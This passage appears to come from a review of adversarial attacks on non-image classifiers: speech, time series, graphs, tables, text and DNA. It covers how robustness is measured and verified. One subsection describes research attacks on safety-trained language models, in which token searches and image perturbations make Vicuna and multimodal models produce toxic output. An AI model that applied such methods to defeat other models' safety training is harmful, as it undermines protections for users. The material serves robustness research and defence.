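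Other recent attacks resemble methods for images and tables. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies a single short sound that, like an adversarial patch, can work across inputs, making the speech recogniser Whisper stop transcribing early whatever the speaker says. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes learned speech features and then synthesises a new recording from them, much as an autoencoder attack changes a table record's vector and then decodes it. Recordings that the researchers made using Whisper-small gave Whisper-large a word error rate of 52.96%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

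### Time series and dynamic time warping

Heart traces and motion-sensor readings are also lists of continuous values, and gradient attacks work on them with little adaptation. Judging which changes are small is harder because, although almost anyone can check that a photograph still shows a cat, few people can tell whether an altered heart trace still shows the same condition.

*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) shows that standard attacks leave visible artefacts in a plotted time series, whereas an attacked photograph looks unchanged. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* that many attacks add slow changes resembling square waves, which stand out in a plot. Their own attack restricts the perturbation to high frequencies and to shapelets, which are short segments typical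 of a class.

As with a shifted image, even a slight delay is a large change under ℓ2. Take a series with one peak, a copy delayed by one step, and a copy without the peak:

| | Values | Squared ℓ2 distance | Warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0 | – | – |
| Delayed | 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Peak removed | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | 18 |

By ℓ2, the delay is a larger change than removing the peak altogether.

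Dynamic time warping aligns two series before comparing them. An alignment must use every value and keep the order, but it can match one value with several. Here it matches the original's first 0 with the first two 0s of the delayed copy, then 1 with 1, 4 with 4 and 1 with 1, and finally the last two 0s with the copy's last 0. Every pair is equal, so the distance is zero. To find the best alignment of series $X$ and $Z$, an algorithm fills in a table of costs:

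$$C_{i,j} = (X_i - Z_j)^2 + \min\{C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j-1}\}$$

$C_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ values of $X$ with the first $j$ values of $Z$, so the last entry is the warping distance.

One alignment matches each value with the value at the same time, which gives the squared ℓ2 distance. The warping distance is the minimum over all alignments, so it is never larger than the squared ℓ2 distance. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a warping budget therefore allows every perturbation that a squared ℓ2 budget of the same size allows, plus others. The additional perturbations include delays and stretches.

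They also argue that warping is better at keeping the correct label. In WISDM, a set of motion recordings, some series from different classes were within an ℓ2 distance of 2 of each other, but standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. An attack could therefore turn a series into a genuine example of another class. A warping budget of the same size still allows all the same perturbations, so warping helps only if attacks can succeed with a smaller budget.

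Warping also relies on timing not affecting the label. One dataset in the study's main tests contains heart recordings from atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognise partly by irregular gaps between beats. Lengthening a flat gap between two beats adds nothing to the dynamic time warping distance, but it could change the diagnosis.

An attacker searching under the warping distance would have to realign the series after every gradient step, which means filling in a table of a million entries each time for a series of 1,000 values. Belkhouja and colleagues instead pick one random alignment at the start and add up the differences along it, which takes at most 1,999 comparisons. This total can't be smaller than the warping distance, so a series that stays within the budget along this alignment also stays within it under the warping distance. They exclude extreme alignments, which match a few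 values with very many and distort the series. With access to the model's gradients, the attack produced every target label for every series in the main tests.

### Adding and removing edges

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network might predict a paper's topic from the words in that paper and in the papers connected to it. Each layer combines a node's values with its neighbours' values, so a two-layer network uses information from up to two edges away.

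An attacker can change the words in a paper, but most attacks add or remove edges. A graph with 1,000 nodes has

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

possible edges, each either present or absent. The attacker can therefore flip any of 499,500 edges, or about 125 billion pairs of edges. For an attack on a single node, the 999 possible edges at that node are the obvious place to start.

Gradients can score these flips much as they score word substitutions. Suppose $A_{uv}$ is 1 when nodes $u$ and $v$ are connected and 0 otherwise, and $g_{uv}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $A_{uv}$. Flipping the edge then changes the loss by roughly $(1-2A_{uv})\,g_{uv}$, which is $g_{uv}$ for adding the edge and $-g_{uv}$ for removing it.

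Suppose a simple network scores a node by averaging its value with its neighbours' values, where +1 points to class A and −1 to class B. A node with value +1 and one neighbour of value +1 scores 1. Connecting it to a −1 node through an edge of strength $a$ changes the score to $(2-a)/(2+a)$. The slope at $a=0$ is −1, so the gradient estimate for a full edge ($a=1$) is a score of 0, but the real score is 0.33. If the node has 19 such neighbours instead, the estimate is 0.90 and the real score is 0.905. The estimate is much more accurate for this node, but adding one edge also changes its score much less.

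*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) found that the gradient sometimes even had the wrong sign in real graph networks. Its greedy attack, Nettack, instead calculates the effect of each flip on a simplified, linear network, where the relevant values can be updated without recalculating everything.

Nettack was tested on selected nodes in several graphs, with the target neural network retrained on each altered graph. On the citation network Cora-ML, the share of these nodes classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. A gradient-sign attack lowered it to 3%, so exact calculation made little difference there. On a network of political blogs, the share was 6% after Nettack and 41% after the gradient attack.

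Nettack can also make the network misclassify a node by altering five of its neighbours and leaving the node itself unchanged. Under this attack, 67% of the targets on Cora-ML were still classified correctly. Classifiers that process each image or table record separately don't have an equivalent weakness.

### Relaxation followed by sampling

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, make the choice of edges continuous by giving every possible edge a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of flipping it. The sum of these numbers must stay within the budget. After each gradient step, a projection enforces this limit by subtracting the same amount from every number and raising any negative result to 0. With a budget of one edge, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

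Finally, the attack draws 20 random sets of edge flips and keeps the most damaging one that stays within the budget. In the example, 77% of draws contain at most one flip.

The researchers attacked a fixed network on Cora, another version of the citation data, and allowed changes equal to 5% of the existing edges. Over five splits of the data, the average error on 1,000 test papers rose from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack raised it to 25.2%, and a simple rule that removes edges within classes and adds edges between them raised it to only 18.9%.

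Rounding after every step helped in images, but it can completely stop an attack on graph edges. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a gradient step raises the value of a missing edge from 0 to 0.2, and rounding returns it to 0. The paper's attack therefore lets small updates accumulate and rounds only at the end.

Large graphs also have too many possible edges to relax all at once. OGB-Arxiv, for example, has 169,343 nodes and about 14.3 billion possible edges. PR-BCD, which *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds on, updates a limited block of edges at a time, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random ones. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) still uses relaxation followed by sampling to rewire edges. It gives each edge a probability and gives a score to each node that the edge might connect to instead.

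### Keeping a graph plausible

Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so attackers use statistical limits as well as a budget:

- **Number of edges per node.** Real graphs often have many nodes with few edges and a few with very many. Nettack rejects a flip if a strict statistical test can distinguish the new distribution from the old.
- **Growth of single nodes.** A local limit might stop an attack from increasing any node's number of edges by more than half.
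- **Connections between neighbours.** *Structack* (2021) also checks how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, since edges between unrelated nodes lower this share.
- **Words that occur together.** When Nettack changes a paper's words, it adds only words that often appear alongside those already there. Without this rule, it added "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

None of these limits guarantees that the correct label stays the same. Nettack's budget in the tests on real networks was the target's number of edges plus two. In the averaging example, a node with $d$ neighbours, all with the value +1, has a total of $d+1$ including its own value. Each added −1 neighbour or removed +1 neighbour lowers the total by 1, so it takes exactly $d+2$ flips to make the total negative. That many flips can replace all the node's neighbours, after which class B may well be the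 correct label.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) tested this on artificial graphs, where researchers can work out the correct label. In one setting, a budget equal to each target node's number of edges plus two was enough to change the correct label of 99.4% of the target nodes.

### Two corrections to the early results

Gradient attacks on graphs are weaker than they had seemed. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows cases where flipping either of two edges lowers the loss but flipping both raises it. The paper instead uses a genetic search over lists of flips, choosing new edges that touch a node under attack. On average, this search lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

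On Cora-ML, with a budget of 5% of the edges at the attacked nodes, EvA reduced a standard graph network's accuracy to 52.95%, compared with 66.48% for PR-BCD. Much of EvA's strength comes from minimizing accuracy directly. An older genetic attack used cross-entropy, which can waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified. Switching an otherwise basic genetic search to accuracy lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 78.86% to 54.02%, and better mutations lowered it only slightly further.

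For attacks on single nodes, PR-BCD did better than EvA when only one edge could be flipped, but EvA did better with two or more. This fits the idea that gradients miss interactions between flips. However, EvA has to run the model many times, which some attackers can't do.

The early tests also made well-connected nodes look easier to attack than they are. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. Most earlier studies followed Nettack and chose targets by the network's confidence or at random, which can leave out nodes with many edges. When Ngo and colleagues included such nodes, even networks without defences misclassified only 5% to 28% of them under attack.

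Zügner and colleagues had reported almost the opposite. After a Nettack attack, the network correctly classified 0.3% of nodes with up to five edges and 5% of nodes with at least 100. The number of flips allowed probably explains much of the difference. Nettack could make 102 flips at a node with 100 edges, while Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five at any node. As the averaging example shows, so few flips barely affect a node with many neighbours.

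### Where something else decides

Whether features are continuous is a good predictor of how attackers search for adversarial examples in all three cases. They follow gradients for sound and time series, and for graphs they use the same scoring, relaxation and genetic search as for text. It is a much weaker predictor of which changes count as small. For speech, that depends on human hearing, which no distance between lists of numbers captures. For time series, it depends on whether timing affects the label.

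In graphs, neighbours matter in a way that neither images nor text would suggest, because the attacker changes which nodes are neighbours. A single new edge can affect predictions for every node within reach of either end. Its effect also depends on whether connected nodes tend to be alike. In Cora they usually share a topic, while in the graph Squirrel they often have different labels. Ngo and colleagues measured how often one flip made a standard graph network misclassify its target:

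| Attack | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| FGA, a gradient attack | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 69.9% |
| Simple rule without gradients | 13.2% | 24.9% |

Nettack did about as well as the gradient attacks on Cora but almost completely failed on Squirrel. Both graphs are discrete and have no grid structure, so similarity between neighbouring nodes can affect how well an attack works even when the type of feature stays the same.

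## Whether discrete inputs make a model more robust

Attacks on text, tables and graphs often fail where similar attacks on images succeed. This suggests an argument:

1. Attacks succeed less often when inputs are discrete or must obey rules.
2. The attacks in these tests are close to the best possible.
3. Therefore, discrete or constrained inputs make a model more robust.

The second premise often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Let $e$ be the share of inputs for which at least one permitted adversarial example exists, and $f$ the share of those inputs for which the attack finds one. Then

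$$\text{success rate} = e \times f$$

A success rate of 8% could mean that 8% of the inputs had adversarial examples and the attack found one for each of them ($e$ = 8%, $f$ = 100%). It could also mean that 80% of the inputs had adversarial examples and the attack found one for only a tenth of those inputs ($e$ = 80%, $f$ = 10%). The model is far more robust in the first case.

Researchers usually know only the product. They can work out $f$ for tree ensembles small enough for an exact search. For greedy search on text, Lei and colleagues' guarantee applies only to two narrow kinds of classifier. In other cases, researchers need test cases with a known answer.

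### Text and image inputs to language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built such test cases after text attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna, a version of the model LLaMA with further training to prevent harmful output. They had tested two attacks on Vicuna and two other models: ARCA, which searches over real tokens, and GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax attack. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens, and they measured how often the altered text made a model produce toxic words.

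| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 1% |

All three models take discrete text, so discreteness alone can't explain why ARCA's success rate ranges from 8% to 84% across them. The models' training must matter too, either because it removes adversarial inputs or because it makes them harder to find.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked four models that also accept images, using projected gradient descent on the pixels, and every attack succeeded. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to an unmodified copy of Vicuna, a language model that had resisted nearly all the text attacks.

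The image attack was less constrained than the text attacks. It started from random noise and could change every pixel, with no tight limit on the size of the change, while the text attacks were limited to 30 tokens. The final changes to the images were still small, with average ℓ2 distances between 0.86 and 3.91, so the lack of a tight limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 and harmless outputs for the test with known answers. They ran the model on very large numbers of short token sequences and chose outputs that only about one sequence in a million produced. Each test case therefore had at least one solution, and an attack passed if it found any input that gave the same output.

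ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. Every test has an adversarial input by construction, so $e$ is 100% and these rates equal $f$. If ARCA were equally poor at finding adversarial inputs for Vicuna, its 8% success rate would mean that they existed in 72% of cases. This is only an illustration, because Vicuna is a different model and the rare outputs in these tests may be harder to reach than toxic words. But the tests show that a failed text attack is very weak evidence of robustness.

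Carlini and colleagues conjecture that better text attacks would succeed on models like Vicuna. They reason partly that an image reaches the language model as a series of vectors, much like word embeddings, so the success of image attacks shows that some vectors cause harmful output. But most vectors match no word, so a model could in principle respond badly to some of them but to no real text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that automated search over text remains inefficient and close to random, and that human experts often find stronger attacks.

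### The dispute over constraints in tables

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) argues that rules between columns make a model more robust. The researchers studied network connections with 11 features and phishing pages with 10, and learned the rules from the data. Their method starts with every possible rule of a simple form and deletes each one that some real record breaks. For example, if no real connection combines the protocol UDP with the service SSH, the method keeps a rule against that combination.

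Up to 82% of the records from projected gradient descent broke at least one rule. The researchers then used a logic solver to try to repair the invalid records. On the phishing data, this restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, because the model classified many of the repaired records correctly and others remained invalid.

Every record that stayed invalid was counted as correctly classified. This is a fair way to score an attack, since an invalid record is not a success. But the solver could change only a fifth of the features, or two out of ten on the phishing data, and it failed to make about 40% of the phishing records valid. The restored accuracy therefore depends partly on how good the solver was.

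Sheatsley and colleagues used the loosest rules their method could learn, to test the model against what they call the worst-case adversary. These rules give an attacker the most freedom, but a true worst case also requires the best possible search. The highest success rate they reported for valid phishing records, 60.0%, may therefore be lower than the true worst case.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their attack, CaFA, under the same kind of rules. The table gives the share of records that, after a solver repaired them, obeyed the rules and fooled the model. TabPGD is the part of CaFA that adapts its steps to the column types.

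| Attack | Phishing pages | Bank marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 67.1% | 26.9% | 51.2% |
| TabPGD | 82.5% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| TabPGD, changing fewer columns | 87.6% | 87.8% | 83.2% |

On the bank data, a tester who used only projected gradient descent would have judged the model robust on almost three-quarters of the records. The model withstood a better search under the same constraints on fewer than one in eight.

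Ben-Tov and colleagues trained their own models, so the 60.0% and 87.6% come from different models. Their version of the earlier gradient attack reached only 32.4% on their phishing model, which suggests the model was not unusually easy to fool. But they may have reproduced the attack imperfectly, since no public code was available.

Their result shows that 60.0% is a wrong estimate of how vulnerable such models are. It doesn't show that rules have no effect, because these rules hardly restrict an attacker. On the bank data, they rejected only 7.9% of deliberately broken records. CaFA's much lower success rate under stricter mined rules may partly reflect a real reduction in adversarial examples, but it too measures only what one attack could achieve.

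An earlier paper with the same first author as the 2021 one, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot, 2020), reached the opposite conclusion, that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. It found that an attacker could still succeed when limited to as few as five random features.

### Checking every permitted input

There is a simple reason to expect some real effect. If every change in a set $S'$ also belongs to a larger set $S$, then for any model and input

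$$\max_{\delta \in S'} L(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta, y)$$

If an attacker searches perfectly, a new rule can only lower $e$ or leave it unchanged, because the rule removes options and adds none.

The inequality applies only when one set contains the other, and it doesn't determine the size of the effect. The possible alterations of a photograph and of a film review are unrelated sets, so the inequality doesn't imply that text classifiers are more robust than image classifiers.

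A finite set of permitted inputs has another advantage for the defender, who can sometimes check all of them. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small convolutional text classifiers. They allowed either synonyms or typos, with one possible typo per letter, always a neighbouring key on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so the number of versions with one, two or three typos is

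$$26 + \binom{26}{2} + \binom{26}{3} = 26 + 325 + 2{,}600 = 2{,}951$$

The HotFlip attack failed to change one classifier's prediction for this sentence, but running the classifier on all 2,951 versions showed that changing "seen" to "sern" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

The next table compares accuracy under HotFlip with accuracy when a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels every permitted version correctly. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and cover only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before any change. Adversarial training here means training on examples generated by HotFlip.

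| Permitted changes | Training | No attack | HotFlip | Every version | $e$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 typos, film reviews | standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 87% | 62% |
| Up to 3 typos, film reviews | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 67% | 8% |
| Up to 3 synonyms, film reviews | standard | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 18% | 90% |
| Up to 3 synonyms, film reviews | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 12% | 79% |
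| Up to 2 typos, news items | standard | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 27% | 58% |
| Up to 2 typos, news items | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 10% | 56% |

For synonyms, the second premise of the argument is nearly true. HotFlip found an adversarial example for 90% of the reviews that had one, so its results are a good estimate of the standard classifier's robustness. The synonym lists were short and allowed at most 5,136 versions of any review, compared with about 1.4 million for typos.

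For typos, HotFlip greatly overestimates a model's robustness after adversarial training. Robust accuracy measured with HotFlip rises from 36.5% to 74.9% with training, while the full check shows a rise from 10.3% to 25.8%. Training removed some adversarial examples, but its main effect was to make the others harder for HotFlip to find, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

Checking every version soon becomes impractical as more typos are allowed. The longest film review in the test has 205 letters that can change, so allowing a fourth typo would add about 71.5 million versions, which would take about 20 hours to check at 1,000 queries per second. *SAFER* (2020) points out that, without extra information about a model's structure, proving robustness to word substitutions requires examining every candidate sentence. An 8-bit image also has a finite number of versions, but there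 can be far too many to check. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, giving up to about $10^{3{,}780}$ versions.

Huang and colleagues use a relaxation for defence, so they don't have to check every permitted text individually. They enclose the embeddings of all permitted texts in one continuous region, then calculate lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted text can fool the classifier. The region also includes blends of embeddings that match no text, which can only make the test stricter.

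Suppose a classifier adds up the values of two words, each of which can be 0, 1 or 4, and errs only if the sum is above 9. The highest possible sum is 4 + 4 = 8, so this one calculation shows that the classifier makes no error on any of the nine possible texts.

The limits can also be too wide. If one unit outputs $x$, which lies between 0 and 4, and another outputs $4-x$, their sum is always 4. A method that treats the units separately uses only the range of each, so it allows any sum from 0 to 8. These errors build up from layer to layer, and the method could verify few texts for ordinary classifiers.

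Huang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to keep the limits tight. For 73.1% of reviews, such a classifier was right on every version with up to three typos, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 74.2%, about five points below the other classifiers. The networks had only a few layers, and the researchers expect looser limits in deeper ones.

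### Word changes and embedding changes in the same classifier

A text classifier that converts words into embeddings allows a more direct comparison of discrete and continuous changes than comparing images with text, because an attacker can either replace words or, with access to the embeddings, move them freely. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) matched the two kinds of change by their effect on the same BERT classifier. They replaced up to 30 words in a film review or 15 in a news item, measured how far the classifier's output moved, and then used projected gradient descent to find the smallest ℓ2 change to the embeddings that moved the output equally far.

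They found a match for most word changes, and the embedding changes were usually small. On film reviews, embedding changes with a distance of 0.2 or less matched 90% of the random replacements and 55% of those from TextFooler, the synonym attack.

The number of replaced words was a poor guide to the matching distance. In one news item about a battery recall, five replacements by TextFooler changed BERT's answer from science and technology to business, while after five random replacements BERT kept its original answer with 90% confidence. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between the number of replaced words and the matching distance was between 0.44 and 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the distance from the text, and its predictions had a rank correlation with the distance of between 0.70 and 0.83.

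The study matches the effects of word changes and embedding changes, so it can't show which leave a model more robust. It suggests that the two exploit related weaknesses, because adversarial training on embeddings also made the classifiers more resistant to word changes. But on news items, the classifier apparently became more resistant to embedding changes than to word changes, since the share of TextFooler's changes that an embedding distance of 0.2 could match fell from 52% to 20% after this training.

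Kuleshov and colleagues also found partial protection on DNA data. Training a gene classifier on small changes to the embeddings raised its accuracy under a discrete attack from 8.9% to 33.9%, far below its 94.7% accuracy without an attack.

### Fewer, harder to find or less harmful

"More robust" can mean that fewer adversarial examples exist, that they are harder to find, or that they do less harm, and the evidence differs for each meaning.

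Tight limits on discrete changes can leave fewer adversarial examples. Only 18% of film reviews had an adversarial example when replacements were limited to Huang and colleagues' synonym lists. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that some classifiers give the same answer for certain texts whichever single word an attacker replaces, even if the new word makes no sense.

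But discrete inputs can have many adversarial examples even under strict rules. The gene classifier had to tell real mouse gene segments from scrambled copies. Kuleshov and colleagues allowed only DNA changes that leave the encoded protein the same. The attack changed about a tenth of the letters and reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. A 400-letter segment has 133 three-letter codons, so even one alternative per codon would give about $10^{40}$ versions that encode the same protein.

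Kuleshov and colleagues also identify a cause of adversarial examples that is specific to discrete inputs. Suppose a set of reviews contains 10,000 neutral words, and each appears 100 times. About 284 of these words will appear at least 60 times in positive reviews by chance. A simple classifier that counts words will multiply the odds of a positive review by 1.5 whenever a word with a 60–40 split appears. Replacing ten neutral words with synonyms from this group multiplies the odds by about 58. A larger vocabulary contains more of these chance correlations, so more discrete values can make a model less robust.

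The evidence that adversarial examples are harder to find is much stronger. When Sheatsley and colleagues enforced their rules at every step, the search sometimes became trapped in a small group of valid records with no valid path to the next group. Adversarial examples in other groups still exist, but a search that moves in small steps won't reach them.

This difficulty offers some protection against an attacker with few queries or little time. It also leads the people who test the model to overestimate its robustness, since they use the same attacks. The protection can disappear without any change to the model, as it did when CaFA replaced projected gradient descent on the bank data.

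Whether discrete inputs make adversarial examples less harmful depends on the system around the model. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that invalid records pose no risk because a vigilant system can discard them, but this holds only if the system checks whether records are valid. Even then, some valid adversarial records will get through. For example, the phishing pages that Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt still worked after the changes.

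An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works on 30% of records, a dishonest loan applicant who can submit only one application has a 30% chance of success, while a criminal with ten independent phishing pages has a 97% chance of getting at least one past the detector.
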